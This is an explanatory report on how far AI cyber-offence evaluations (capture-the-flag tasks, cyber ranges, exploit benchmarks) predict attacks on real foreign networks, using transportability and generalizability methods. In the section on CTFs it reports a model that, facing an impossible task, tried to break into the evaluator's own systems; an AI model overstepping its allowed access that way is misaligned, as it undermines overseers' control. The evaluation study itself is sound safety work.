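# Whether cyber capability tests on one's own systems predict success against foreign targets

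## What the tests measure and what they are used to predict

AI cyber capability evaluations test how well an AI system can attack computers. AI developers, private testing firms and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) run them before a model's release. The testers mostly use systems of their own, such as hacking puzzles, laboratory copies of commercial software and simulated company networks, because breaking into other people's computers without permission is a crime in most countries. But the people who read the results usually care about attacks on other people's computers, such as those in banks, ministries and power stations.

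A foreign target is a system that the tester neither built nor controls, whether it belongs to another state or to a hospital in the next town. Researchers use the term transfer when success on a test carries over to a target that differs from the test. External validity is a more general term for the degree to which a result found in one setting holds in another. The external validity of cyber evaluations depends a good deal on how the tests work.

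### How an evaluation runs

The system under test is usually an agent, an AI model that acts over many steps by running commands and reading the results. A language model on its own only produces text, so testers add a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to divide up work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on a model it released in September 2026, describes one such agent. For the tests that its own security experts supervised, OpenAI ran Astra in Codex, its coding scaffold, with web access and up to 64 subagents, additional agents that take on parts of the job.

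The testers then state a goal, and how much else they provide varies widely. In ExploitGym, a public set of 869 tasks, the agent gets a description of a software flaw and an input that triggers it, and has to turn these into a working exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the target run the attacker's commands. In the expert-supervised tests, Astra started with an objective, the target's source code and some standard research tools. The experts watched for safety and checked the findings, but OpenAI forbade them to offer ideas or steer the work.

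Testers may also set a budget that limits an agent's time or its tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. OpenAI capped tokens but not time in its ExploitGym runs. The number of attempts is also part of the budget and is easy to overlook in a headline score. On ExploitBench, another public set of tasks, an agent gets credit on each task for whatever it achieved across five attempts.

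The criteria for success range from very simple to fairly elaborate. ExploitGym requires proof that the agent ran code on the target, and a second AI system then checks that the agent used the intended flaw and no shortcut. There is no partial credit. ExploitBench gives partial credit on a ladder of 16 separate capabilities, and any attempt that reaches the top gets full marks. Percentages from tests scored this differently are not comparable, even when they appear in the same document.

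Testers often switch off a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. With safeguards on, commercial models refuse many hacking requests, and separate monitoring systems block others. AISI disabled the safeguards for the tests it describes in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The security writer Gooding notes in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI also ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym without production safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) similarly warns that the company's scores reflect the access it grants to approved defenders, not the default product. Such results apply to users who have privileged access or have got round the safeguards, and an ordinary customer would probably do worse.

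OpenAI calls its scores a lower bound because longer runs, better prompts or a different scaffold might raise them. This is fair for performance on the test, but it does not make the scores a lower bound for success against a foreign target, which may be harder than anything the testers set up.

### From puzzles to live networks

The tests can be roughly ordered by how closely they resemble a real attack. The lowest is the capture-the-flag task (CTF), a self-contained hacking puzzle that the agent solves by recovering a hidden string called a flag. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, says CTFs are attractive because a computer can grade them by matching one string, and public competitions supply human solving times for comparison. He also notes that many involve only Linux servers, that the network is at best a handful of machines that can all reach each other, with few false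 trails, and that CTFs that model good defensive monitoring are very hard to find. Ghanem says an agent's ability to avoid detection is probably the first thing he would want to check.

Tests on known flaws use real software. ExploitBench consists of 41 publicly documented flaws in V8, the component of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The agent receives the flawed version, the repaired version and the patch between them, so it only has to exploit a flaw that someone else has already found. V8 keeps much of its ordinary protection during the test, but the rest of the browser is missing. As Gooding points out, a perfect score does not measure whether an agent could discover a way into an arbitrary browser.

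A cyber range is a simulated network of many machines, built for practising or measuring attack and defence. Good ones have several operating systems, internal firewalls and working monitoring tools, and their builders can check whether the agent caused some real effect, such as carrying data out of the network. Ghanem thinks that few suitable ranges exist partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks. Many ranges contain a planted attack path, a route to compromise that the builders put there on purpose. AISI built one such range, called The Last Ones, to simulate a small and weakly defended company. Planting a path lets testers attribute a failure to the agent, because they know that a solution exists, but real networks offer no guarantee of a way in. Ranges may also start from assumed compromise, with the attacker already inside the network, as AISI's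 did when Ghanem described them.

The next step up is a range that simulates a hardened target, meaning a system whose owners have patched it, configured it tightly and protected it with several security controls. Such a range contains no planted path, so even its builders do not know beforehand whether an attack can succeed. One example is AISI's Zero Energy, which *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) describes as an enterprise network whose design went through a security review.

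In another kind of test, testers install widely used software on their own machines and ask the agent to find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. OpenAI did this with a browser and with the kernel of an operating system, the core program that controls everything else on a computer. Astra broke the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they set the model to work on the official release, and it succeeded after a further 12 hours. Although this small difference did not prevent the exploit here, specialists who were trying to make the test realistic had initially missed it.

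The last step before a foreign target is a live network whose owner has consented to the attack. Red teams, groups authorised to attack an organisation to test its defences, traditionally do this work. Such a network has real users, real clutter and sometimes an active defender, a person or program that watches for attacks and responds as they happen. The owner's consent gives the tester some of the owner's control, which an attacker on a foreign target doesn't have. The tester and owner agree on what is out of bounds, and either can stop the test.

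The order is only approximate. A browser tested in a laboratory is real software, but it is tested outside any organisation. A cyber range includes an organisation, but a fictional one. The browser test is the better guide to breaking software, and the range is the better guide to getting through an organisation.

### Ranking, level and threshold

People use these tests to make three different predictions, and often shift between them. The first is a ranking, the claim that system A will do better than system B. On Sandbox Bench, an internal OpenAI set of 22 CTF-style tasks built almost entirely on zero-days, Astra solved ten and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved one. It would be surprising if Sol were the stronger attacker elsewhere. A ranking can hold in a new setting even if both systems' scores fall sharply, as long as they fall about equally.

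A foreign target may not reduce every model's performance equally. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing firm Irregular, reports that Astra averaged 100% on the firm's short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, against 85% for Sol. The two were nearly level on its evasion tasks, at 52% and 51%. If the foreign target has an alert security team, the gap between the models could be much smaller than the gap in their flaw-finding scores. Tests also stop separating models once they are too easy. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at its lowest reasoning effort, so no later model can score higher, and OpenAI has retired its older capture-the-flag (CTF) suite because models were solving nearly all of it.

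Predicting level, or how often a system will succeed, is more ambitious. Astra succeeded on 10 of 22 tasks, or 45%, but this rate can't be expected to hold across the world's comparable software, because OpenAI chose the tasks rather than sampling them at random. Success rates also depend on how retries are counted. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten long attack scenarios, Astra solved nine at least once, but its average success rate was 59%. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who can fail unnoticed and try again, as an agent in a laboratory always can. On a monitored network, a failed attempt may alert the defender, so the average is the better starting point, though neither may be a good one.

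The remaining prediction is about a threshold, which is whether the agent can carry out a given attack at all. One success shows that it can, at least against the system it attacked. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the agent might have succeeded with a larger budget. Safety policy relies mainly on threshold predictions and applies them to targets that are not in the test.

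### OpenAI's "Critical" threshold

Several AI developers have published safety frameworks in which they promise stronger precautions once a model reaches a stated level of capability. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the highest level for cybersecurity is Critical. A model reaches that level if, with no human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them, or if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a high-level goal.

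OpenAI relies largely on laboratory tests to judge both conditions, although they concern the world outside the laboratory. It rated the GPT-5.6 models High, the level below Critical, and reported that in testing they could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks against hardened targets. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out Critical for Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded from a set of automated benchmarks and the browser and kernel tests that Astra meets the threshold, the first model it has placed there. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) included evaluations for the same threshold in its assessment of the next generation, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol.

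The finding looks well founded for most of the first condition. A browser in a laboratory runs the same code as the browser in a foreign ministry, so an exploit for the official release is strong evidence about that software wherever it runs. The word "many" is less well supported, because it is an inference from the expert-led results OpenAI describes for two products. The meaning of "hardened" is also unclear. OpenAI applies the word to both products that Astra broke, while Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, even in FrontierCyber, its test on real software and hardware. Irregular's targets may have been tougher, or the two organisations may define the word differently.

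The second condition describes a whole operation against a defended target, and an attack on a browser or a kernel on a test machine is not one. OpenAI does not need to show that Astra meets this condition, because either one is enough for a "Critical" rating, and the company's plain-language summary of the finding follows the first. But a reader who takes "Critical" to mean that Astra could break into a given foreign network and reach its goal there is confusing the second condition with the first.

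Because of the finding, and the suspicion that came before it, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, added monitoring that can stop the model in the middle of a task, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber abilities. The company expected these measures to obstruct some legitimate defensive work too. If laboratory results overstate what a model can do to foreign targets, defenders needlessly go without a useful tool. If the results understate it, a developer may release a dangerous model with weak safeguards. Governments face a similar problem when they use a test result to predict what a rival could do to their power grid, or what they could do to a rival's.

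### Five suspected obstacles to transfer

Five differences between test systems and foreign targets are the usual suspects when people doubt that a result will transfer.

- An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside world, and an agent that works over a network cannot reach across one directly.
- Legacy software, meaning old programs that organisations still depend on, seldom appears in tests and may be unfamiliar to a model, although its age can also make it easier to attack.
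- Bespoke hardware is a particular worry in operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as power stations and factories, because testers often have to imitate devices that they cannot obtain.
- Insider knowledge is something testers tend to give away, in the form of source code, patches or a description of the flaw, whereas the owner of a foreign target gives an attacker nothing.
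- Familiarity with the test environment can inflate a score, as when Astra failed to exploit the flaw that one ExploitBench task had assigned to it, recalled a different published flaw in the same software, and OpenAI saw it succeed with that one instead.

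## What a result on one system can logically say about another

A list of the ways a prediction might fail gives no grounds for making one. In *External Validity*, the computer scientists Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) make the same complaint about most academic writing on generalisation. They argue that researchers like to cite "threats" to a generalisation because it looks prudent, while stating the assumptions behind one invites criticism. They set out to state those assumptions formally. They call the problem transportability, which they define as a licence to apply an experimental result to a new population in which nobody can run the experiment. An evaluator with a laboratory result usually can't repeat the test on the foreign target.

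### Reweighting by type of environment

Their leading example is a medical trial. Researchers measure how a treatment affects each age group in Los Angeles and want to predict its effect in New York, where people are older on average. If people of the same age respond the same way in both cities, the researchers don't need a second trial. They can average the Los Angeles effects, weighting each age group by its share of New York's population.

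An evaluator can do the same with types of computer environment in place of ages. Call the type z. It might stand for "has a security team watching" or "runs unpatched software", or for some combination of many such features. The expected success rate is then a sum over all the types:

P(success on targets) = Σ P(success given z) × (share of z among targets)

The tests supply the first factor, but the evaluator needs another source for the second, which is a fact about the world's networks. The prediction holds under two conditions. First, z must include every feature that affects success and differs in frequency between the tests and the targets. Second, the testers must have tried the agent on every value of z that occurs among the targets.

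In an example with invented numbers, an agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts on networks without defenders and 30% of its attempts on networks with them. If 70% of the targets have defenders, its expected overall success rate is (0.9 × 0.3) + (0.3 × 0.7) = 0.48, or 48%.

If the testers had never run the agent against a defender, the undefended targets would still contribute 0.27, but the defended ones could contribute anything from zero to 0.70. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.97, and further runs on undefended networks would not narrow this range. Assuming that defenders never make an attack easier would narrow it a little, because the agent's success rate against them would then be at most 0.9, which lowers the upper limit to 0.90. To narrow the range much further, the evaluator needs either a test with defenders or someone's estimate of how often the agent would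 succeed against them.

Even when the tests are complete, an analyst may not know what share of the targets have defenders. If the analyst knows only that the share is between 50% and 90%, the expected success rate is between 0.36 and 0.60. This uncertainty is likely to be large for foreign targets, because organisations don't publish their defences.

Ranking two agents takes less information than estimating their success rates. If one agent beats another on every type of environment, it also beats it on any mixture of them, whatever their shares. If each agent is better on some types, the ranking depends on the mixture. Suppose a second agent succeeds in 0.8 of its attempts without defenders and 0.5 with them. The first agent is then better if fewer than a third of the targets have defenders, and worse if more than a third do. A test without defenders would favour the first agent in both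 cases.

Pearl and Bareinboim point out that nothing carries over between two populations that share no mechanism at all. Computer systems are far from this extreme, since organisations all over the world run the same browsers and operating systems. But they have much less in common in how they configure and monitor that software. This is one reason to expect an exploit to transfer better than a whole operation.

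### Choosing the types

The condition that z captures what matters is harder to meet than it looks. In a second example, Pearl and Bareinboim suppose researchers know how well their patients speak a language but not how old they are. Language skill has no effect on the treatment but tends to go with age. The Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged if New Yorkers differ from Angelenos in skill only because they learn languages younger, but the researchers may have to adjust it if New Yorkers differ because they are older. The recorded data could look the same in both cases, so the researchers need to know why the cities differ, which they can't learn from statistics alone.

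Cyber evaluators risk making this mistake because the features an outsider can observe, such as an organisation's size or sector, are often proxies for the quality of its defences. Suppose large companies in the testers' own country are hard to break into only because they employ more security staff. If small organisations abroad also employ plenty of security staff, a prediction that reweights by size will overestimate the chance of breaking into them, even if the analyst knows every organisation's size exactly.

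In a third example, the treatment changes z, as when a drug raises the level of a marker in a patient's blood. The correct weights are then the shares of z after treatment. A security team's alertness behaves similarly. Few teams are investigating an intrusion on an ordinary day, but a clumsy agent would alert many of them, and a quiet one might alert hardly any. Counting the alert teams before the attack therefore gives the wrong weights, and the right ones differ from agent to agent. It seems better to define z by something fixed before the attack, such as whether the network has a staffed monitoring team, and to let that team react during the test.

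### A chain of steps

An intrusion usually takes several steps, and a fall in the success rate of a few of them can greatly reduce the chance of completing them all. If an intrusion has six independent steps, each with a 95% chance of success (the numbers are again illustrative), the agent completes all six about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). If defences cut the success rate of two steps to 50% and leave the other four unchanged, the agent completes all six only about 20% of the time. An evaluator who looked only at the average success rate per step would see a fall from 95% to 80% and might think the defences fairly weak.

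Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) note in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that multiplying the figures for each step is exact, without assuming independence, if each figure is the chance of passing that step given success in all the earlier ones. Testers who measure each step separately, from a fresh start, don't have those figures. Their results allow a range of overall success rates, depending on whether the failures tend to fall in the same runs. For six steps at 0.95, the range is 70% to 95%. With two of the steps at 0.5, it is zero to 50%, so the 20% estimate depends heavily on assuming independence.

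In practice, there is good reason to doubt that success on one step is independent of success on another. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection, so its chances of success on different steps rise together. They add that modelling these links quickly gets harder as quantities are added, because five quantities have ten pairwise correlations and ten have 45.

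### Some target and a named target

If an agent has a 20% chance of getting into each of 20 networks, and the outcomes are independent, it has about a 99% chance of getting into at least one and will get into four on average. The same test result therefore implies that the agent will almost certainly get into some target but probably not into a specific one named in advance.

Which prediction matters depends on the attacker. A criminal gang seeking ransom can extort any organisation it manages to break into. An intelligence service that wants a particular ministry's files gains nothing from breaking into 19 other organisations unless one of them offers a route to the ministry. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between a campaign, which may reach hundreds or thousands of potential victims,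 and an attack, which has one.

The 99% figure also depends on the targets failing independently. If all 20 use the same software, such as a security product, and the agent beats it either everywhere or nowhere, the chance of at least one success drops back to 20%.

For a named target, the average over a population reflects only the analyst's uncertainty about which kind of network the target runs. In the earlier illustration, each network has a success rate of 0.9 or 0.3, and none has the average rate of 0.48. An analyst who finds out which kind the ministry runs can use that rate instead of the average. The average also doesn't show whether repeated attempts would help. If a 20% rate means that every attempt has a one-in-five chance, at least one of five independent attempts on the same network will succeed about two thirds of the time. If it means that the agent can always get into a fifth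 of networks and never into the rest, five attempts are no better than one. Testers can distinguish these cases only by making repeated attempts on several networks.

### Many runs on one network

Repeated runs on a single test network give a precise estimate of an agent's success rate, but only on that network. Suppose an agent succeeds in all 12 independent runs on one cyber range. If its true success rate there were 78%, it would do this only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05). The result therefore puts the rate above about 78%, with 95% one-sided confidence, which is strong for a dozen runs.

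But all 12 runs took place in one environment, so an evaluator who wants to learn about networks in general has to count the range as a single draw. Even if the range were a random pick from all the networks of interest, one success would only show, at the same confidence, that the agent can break into more than 5% of them. Establishing the 78% figure for networks would take successes on 12 different networks. In practice, builders choose what to put in a range, often including a planted attack path, so it isn't a random draw.

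### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for working out how far a score depends on the particular conditions of a test. It is easiest to understand with a school exam. A pupil's mark depends on how good the pupil is, on how hard the exam is, and on whether this exam happens to suit this pupil. For an AI evaluation, the simplest version is

score = overall mean + model effect + scenario effect + model-by-scenario interaction

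and the analyst estimates how much of the variance, or spread, in the scores comes from each source. A hard scenario lowers every model's score and leaves their order alone. The interaction is what upsets a ranking, because it means that a model which does well on one scenario may do badly on the next. For predicting a level, the scenario effect matters as well.

In *Measuring Safety in Autonomous Penetration Testing*, a 2026 Stanford course project, Ho applied this method to hacking agents. Ho gave four small or inexpensive models 30 minutes each on two simulated targets, a business website and the control system of a water-treatment plant. Automated checks recorded whether the agents kept the services running and whether they exposed private data or put the plant into an unsafe state. Ho combined the results into one safety score per run. Differences between models accounted for 75.0% of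 the variance in these scores, the interaction between model and scenario for 22.2%, and differences between scenarios for 2.8%.

The generalizability coefficient, calculated from these components, measures the reliability of a ranking on a scale from 0 to 1. It equals M / (M + I/n), where M is the model variance, I is the interaction variance and n is the number of scenarios. The coefficient is 0.87 for Ho's two scenarios and would have been 0.77 with only one.

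These figures are less reliable than they look. Ho ran each model only once per scenario, so the interaction can't be distinguished from chance, and there are only eight scores to estimate from. Two scenarios also give little information about how much scenarios vary, so the 2.8% is weak evidence that the choice of environment hardly matters. Ho calls the study a pilot and says it doesn't support a definitive ranking.

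More importantly for transfer, the percentages measure how safely the agents behaved, not how well they attacked. Ho's separate counts of the flaws each agent found look less stable. GPT-5.1 Codex Mini found 8 of 11 known flaws on the website, ahead of Claude Haiku's 7, but only 2 of 10 at the water plant, where Haiku found 8. Ho did not apply the same method to the unweighted shares of flaws found, but doing so attributes about 60% of the variance to the model and 40% to the interaction. These figures are rough and come from the same eight runs, but they suggest that success at finding flaws could depend more on the environment than the safety scores do.

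In a larger study of the effect of the scaffold, *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 29,923 agent runs on nine benchmarks, none of them about hacking. The benchmarks ranked complete systems, meaning a model together with its scaffold, very reliably, with coefficients of 0.94 to 0.99. They ranked the underlying models less reliably, with coefficients of 0.15 to 0.84, because some models do well with one scaffold and badly with another. So a developer's result with its own scaffold may be a poor guide to how the same model would perform in an attacker's.

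Adding tasks doesn't fix this, because each source of error shrinks only when testers take more samples of that source. More tasks average out the effect of which tasks were chosen, but not the effect of which scaffold was chosen. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an infinite number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of any of the nine model rankings by no more than about 0.10. Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks, instead of one, helped much more, raising the projected reliability from about 0.44 to 0.75.

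*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports a similar analysis of safety benchmarks, in which the interaction between model and benchmark accounts for about 59% of the random variance. The overall coefficient is 0.25, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.88, so the reliability of the ranking is almost entirely uncertain.

Hardy and colleagues limit their estimates to new tasks that resemble the old ones. Generalizability theory treats the scenarios in a test as a sample from a larger collection, and its coefficients apply only to that collection. If none of the scenarios contains an active defender, the measured variance doesn't include the effect of defenders, and the coefficient could be close to 1 even if the ranking fails on every defended network. The method can estimate how much the type of environment matters only for the types that were tested.

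### Errors in both directions

Laboratory results can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, though people often discuss only the second possibility. Missing defences inflate the results, as the fall from 74% to 20% in the chain of steps illustrates, and so does giving the agent source code. Other features of a test lower them.

A test's result depends partly on its time budget. OpenAI's 29-hour browser attack would have counted as a failure in a test that stopped after a day. More time also allows retries. In the illustrative chain, if the agent can retry each of the two defended steps once without raising an alarm, its chance of completing all six steps rises from 20% to about 46%.

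A poor scaffold can have a similar effect. Hardy and colleagues estimate an 84% probability that scaffold choice affects which tasks an agent solves more than model choice does. An attacker with a better scaffold might therefore succeed where the testers' agent failed.

A range may also offer fewer ways in than a real network. Anterola and colleagues note that AISI's range The Last Ones has a fixed initial access path so that results are comparable, whereas a real attacker can choose between several. If two independent routes each work 30% of the time, an attacker who can try both gets in 51% of the time.

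There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. If a test has a small budget and no defenders, an evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether it is too high or too low for the foreign target. Results are easiest to interpret when an agent fails under easy conditions or succeeds under hard ones. If an agent fails on an undefended network despite a generous budget and a good scaffold, it will probably also fail on a similar network with defenders. If it succeeds against an active defender on a small budget, it will probably also succeed without a defender. Success under easy conditions, such as on an undefended range, is more ambiguous, as is failure under hard ones.

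### Filling the gaps with expert estimates

When nobody has tested a type of environment, analysts often ask experts what would happen there. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues tried this in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (March 2025) for one step of one attack, in which a criminal group develops and deploys malware inside a large company. They told the experts that the group succeeds 25% of the time without AI, then showed them five tasks, in order of difficulty, from Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. For each task, the experts estimated the group's chances of success with a model that could solve that task but nothing harder.

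The estimates rose to between 40% and 65% for a model that could solve the hardest tasks. The organisers had divided the experts into two groups, and most of this spread came from a disagreement between the groups about transfer itself, which the organisers needed them to estimate. On the fourth task, one group estimated 55% to 60% and the other estimated 33%. The first group thought that a model able to solve such hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought that CTFs are isolated problems, that real malware development is messier, and that few criminals know how to get the most out of a model.

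Only seven experts answered every question, and the organisers discarded the answers of two who had misread the questions. Some experts also asked what level of defence to assume, that is, which z to use.

Murray and colleagues' December 2025 study extends the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a top-tier state. For each kind, they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage if it does. To calculate the chance of success, they divide the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do, and multiply the probabilities of completing each step. They use historical data and expert review to set the values for a world without AI. They then estimate how each value depends on the hardest task that a model can solve on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real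 software flaws. A simulation repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of expected annual losses.

Nine human experts made these estimates for one of the nine attacks, ransomware against small companies. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues asked a language model to play five cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the answers for plausibility. On the ransomware attack, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the risk model multiplies the estimates together, the human experts' estimates produced a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases more than ten times larger.

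The results imply that the AI of the time increased the risk for seven of the nine attacks. Espionage, the scenario closest to the question of foreign state targets, is one of the two exceptions. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools would get in the way of such skilled spies. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowered the average for purely mathematical reasons. The result is not evidence that AI doesn't help spies.

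Murray and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. They don't model how defenders would react to AI-assisted attacks. They treat each step as either a success or a failure, so the calculation leaves out partial successes that alert the defender. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving access, although several of the attacks rely on it. Data on real attacks are limited because attackers rarely publicise their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and think the comparisons between risks are more useful.

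Later work uses a more realistic indicator than the puzzles but still relies on guesswork. A July 2026 cyber model by Anterola and colleagues also multiplies the number of attacks, the chance of success and the harm per success. Its evidence about AI capability comes from results on AISI's 32-step range. Anterola and colleagues call these results the best public proxy available but warn that they don't directly estimate success in real crime. They chose the values for success, attack volume and access to the AI themselves, and offer them as illustrations. They took the total for cyber harm without AI from an outside estimate of about $500 billion a year, but even that has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

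In their September 2026 review, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts and was co-written by several people who built the 2025 models, Jackson and colleagues find much the same faults across the field. Most models, they write, treat their quantities as independent and assume a defender who never adapts. Analysts rely on expert judgement partly because existing tests don't measure the inputs the models require. Using language models as the experts is circular, since the estimates then come from the same kind of system whose danger is in question. No one can yet check the results properly either. Actuaries can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophic attacks these models are meant to anticipate have not happened, and the records of lesser attacks are poor.

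*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) models risk with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows link each factor to the others that affect its probability. Security controls are among the factors, so an analyst can estimate how the risk changes when a target has better protection, though the probabilities still come largely from experts. Jackson and colleagues point out that the arrows in a standard Bayesian network can't form a loop. Without extensions, the network can't represent an attack that alerts a defender, whose response then changes the attack.

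## Isolated hacking tasks and the problem of familiarity

Murray and colleagues had experts estimate cyber risk from scores on capture-the-flag tasks (CTFs). The experts disagreed most about how much those scores indicate about hacking outside such puzzles. Much of the public record of AI progress in hacking consists of CTF scores. CTFs also resemble a foreign target less than any other common test does, and a model may have already encountered the same or very similar puzzles.

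### What a CTF leaves out

An attacker on a foreign target must first work out what machines an organisation runs and which of them are worth attention. In a CTF, the agent receives a file or a server address, usually with a short description of the task. Sometimes the description nearly gives away the solution. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, identified three tasks in a widely used set where the agent only has to run the file it receives, and the prompt hints at this.

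The agent also knows that a flaw exists, so it makes sense to keep trying. Someone attacking a well-run company's web server may spend six hours looking for a flaw that isn't there. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes how a model behaved when a configuration error had made a cyber task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage. After a security incident with one of its own models, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, now includes a CTF with no permitted solution in its pre-release tests.

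Most CTFs contain few or no irrelevant machines. This matters because, according to Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, the models of late 2025 often wrote correct individual commands, but in larger environments they lost track of the network and couldn't work out what to test next when they hit a dead end. A single puzzle tests little beyond the commands. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds that the main security benchmarks don't cover chaining several exploits or how an attacker directs compromised machines.

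A CTF doesn't penalize an agent for being noticed. In July 2026, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (*Beyond Success Rate*, 2026) ran a range of models on Cybench, the 40-task public set that Murray's experts had used. GPT-5.5 solved 94.1% of the tasks, averaging about 21 tool calls per task (a tool call is usually one command or script). DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86.4%, averaging about 145. Many of those calls probably ran on the agent's own machine, where no defender would see them. But if a similar share of each agent's calls reached the target, DeepSeek's agent would be much easier to catch, and the eight-point gap in scores doesn't show that.

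The agent also knows to stop when it finds the flag. Kassianik and colleagues let their agents submit up to three answers per attempt, and a correct answer ended the task. An intruder in a foreign network has to judge whether they have found the right files, whether going deeper is worth the risk, and when to leave.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

According to Irregular, scores on Cybench rose from 10% in early 2024 to 82% in November 2025, with most of the rise in the second half of 2025. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise for CTFs more generally, from 6% to over 75% in twenty months. That figure comes from *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), an October 2025 collection of tests built by several of the same researchers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 75% of its 23 basic tasks but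 only 46% of its Cybench tasks, far below the 82% Irregular gives for the following month. Irregular's figure came largely from developers' own reports on subsets of the tasks, and solve rates mean little unless the task list and scaffold are known.

In early 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93% on Cybench, but it later found that its grader had marked some correct answers wrong and corrected the score to 100%. Anthropic ran 35 Cybench tasks on Claude Mythos Preview, which it released to selected partners in April 2026, and the model solved every task on all ten attempts. Anthropic concluded that Cybench no longer provided enough information about the best models. Anthropic's summary of cyber results for the later Claude Mythos 5.1 listed four tests: ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym.

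Agents have done about as well in competitions. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), by the makers of an agent called CAI, reports that CAI solved 91% to 94% of the tasks across several events. The makers call CTFs of this type obsolete as tests, though they think the few unsolved tasks may still be useful. They also say that CAI's wins don't guarantee real-world success, and they blame researchers for tuning agents to capture flags.

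Some of the newest scores are lower than older ones. In the July 2026 runs by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% of Cybench, well below what Anthropic had reported for the older Opus 4.6. They used the harder version of the prompts and stopped each attempt once it had cost $2.10. When they rescored an earlier run of Opus 4.8 as if the limit had been $0.80, its result fell from 74.4% to 55.6%, so the spending limit clearly mattered. Under the $2.10 limit, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek v4 Flash, two Chinese models that anyone can download, each solved about 86%.

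### Published solutions in the training data

People who enter CTF competitions often publish write-ups explaining how they solved each task. If a model was trained on much of the web, its training data may include these write-ups, so it may be solving an old task partly from memory. It would not have this help against a ministry's network, because nobody publishes a write-up of one in advance.

To avoid this problem, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, entered agents in live competitions. They ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each in two scaffolds, on five competitions in 2025 and on 180 tasks from 2017 to 2023. With three attempts per task, the agents solved an average of 14.4% of the old tasks and 6.3% of the live ones. If the live tasks were no harder, familiarity would account for more than half of the score on the old ones.

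That condition is hard to check. A website that rates CTF events gives the two groups broadly comparable weights, but it rates whole events, not single tasks, and Lee and colleagues had no access to the models' training data. They also reran the old tasks with an added instruction not to use any prior knowledge of the assignment. GPT-4.1 and Gemini then solved 35 of 360, down from 49. This suggests that prior knowledge helped, but the drop could be partly chance. The instruction also can't remove what a model learned in training, and it may also have led the models to avoid some legitimate methods.

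The three models ranked in the same order on old and live tasks, which fits the idea that rankings transfer better than absolute scores. This is weak evidence because the live scores were within two points of each other. The ranking of complete agents (models with their scaffolds) changed. GPT-4.1 in the D-CIPHER scaffold came third of six on the old tasks and tied for last on the live ones.

Kassianik and colleagues tested memory more directly, though on a defensive task. They used an old public set of 31 questions about recorded intrusions, which an agent normally answers by searching the victim's logs, but took away the logs and every other tool. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 still earned between 50% and 55% of the points, while GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Fable 5 earned only 13% to 15%. Some of the answers may be easy to guess, but that wouldn't explain why Sol did so much better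 than Luna, a model from the same family. If models differ this much in what they remember, familiarity can distort how they rank as well as how high they score.

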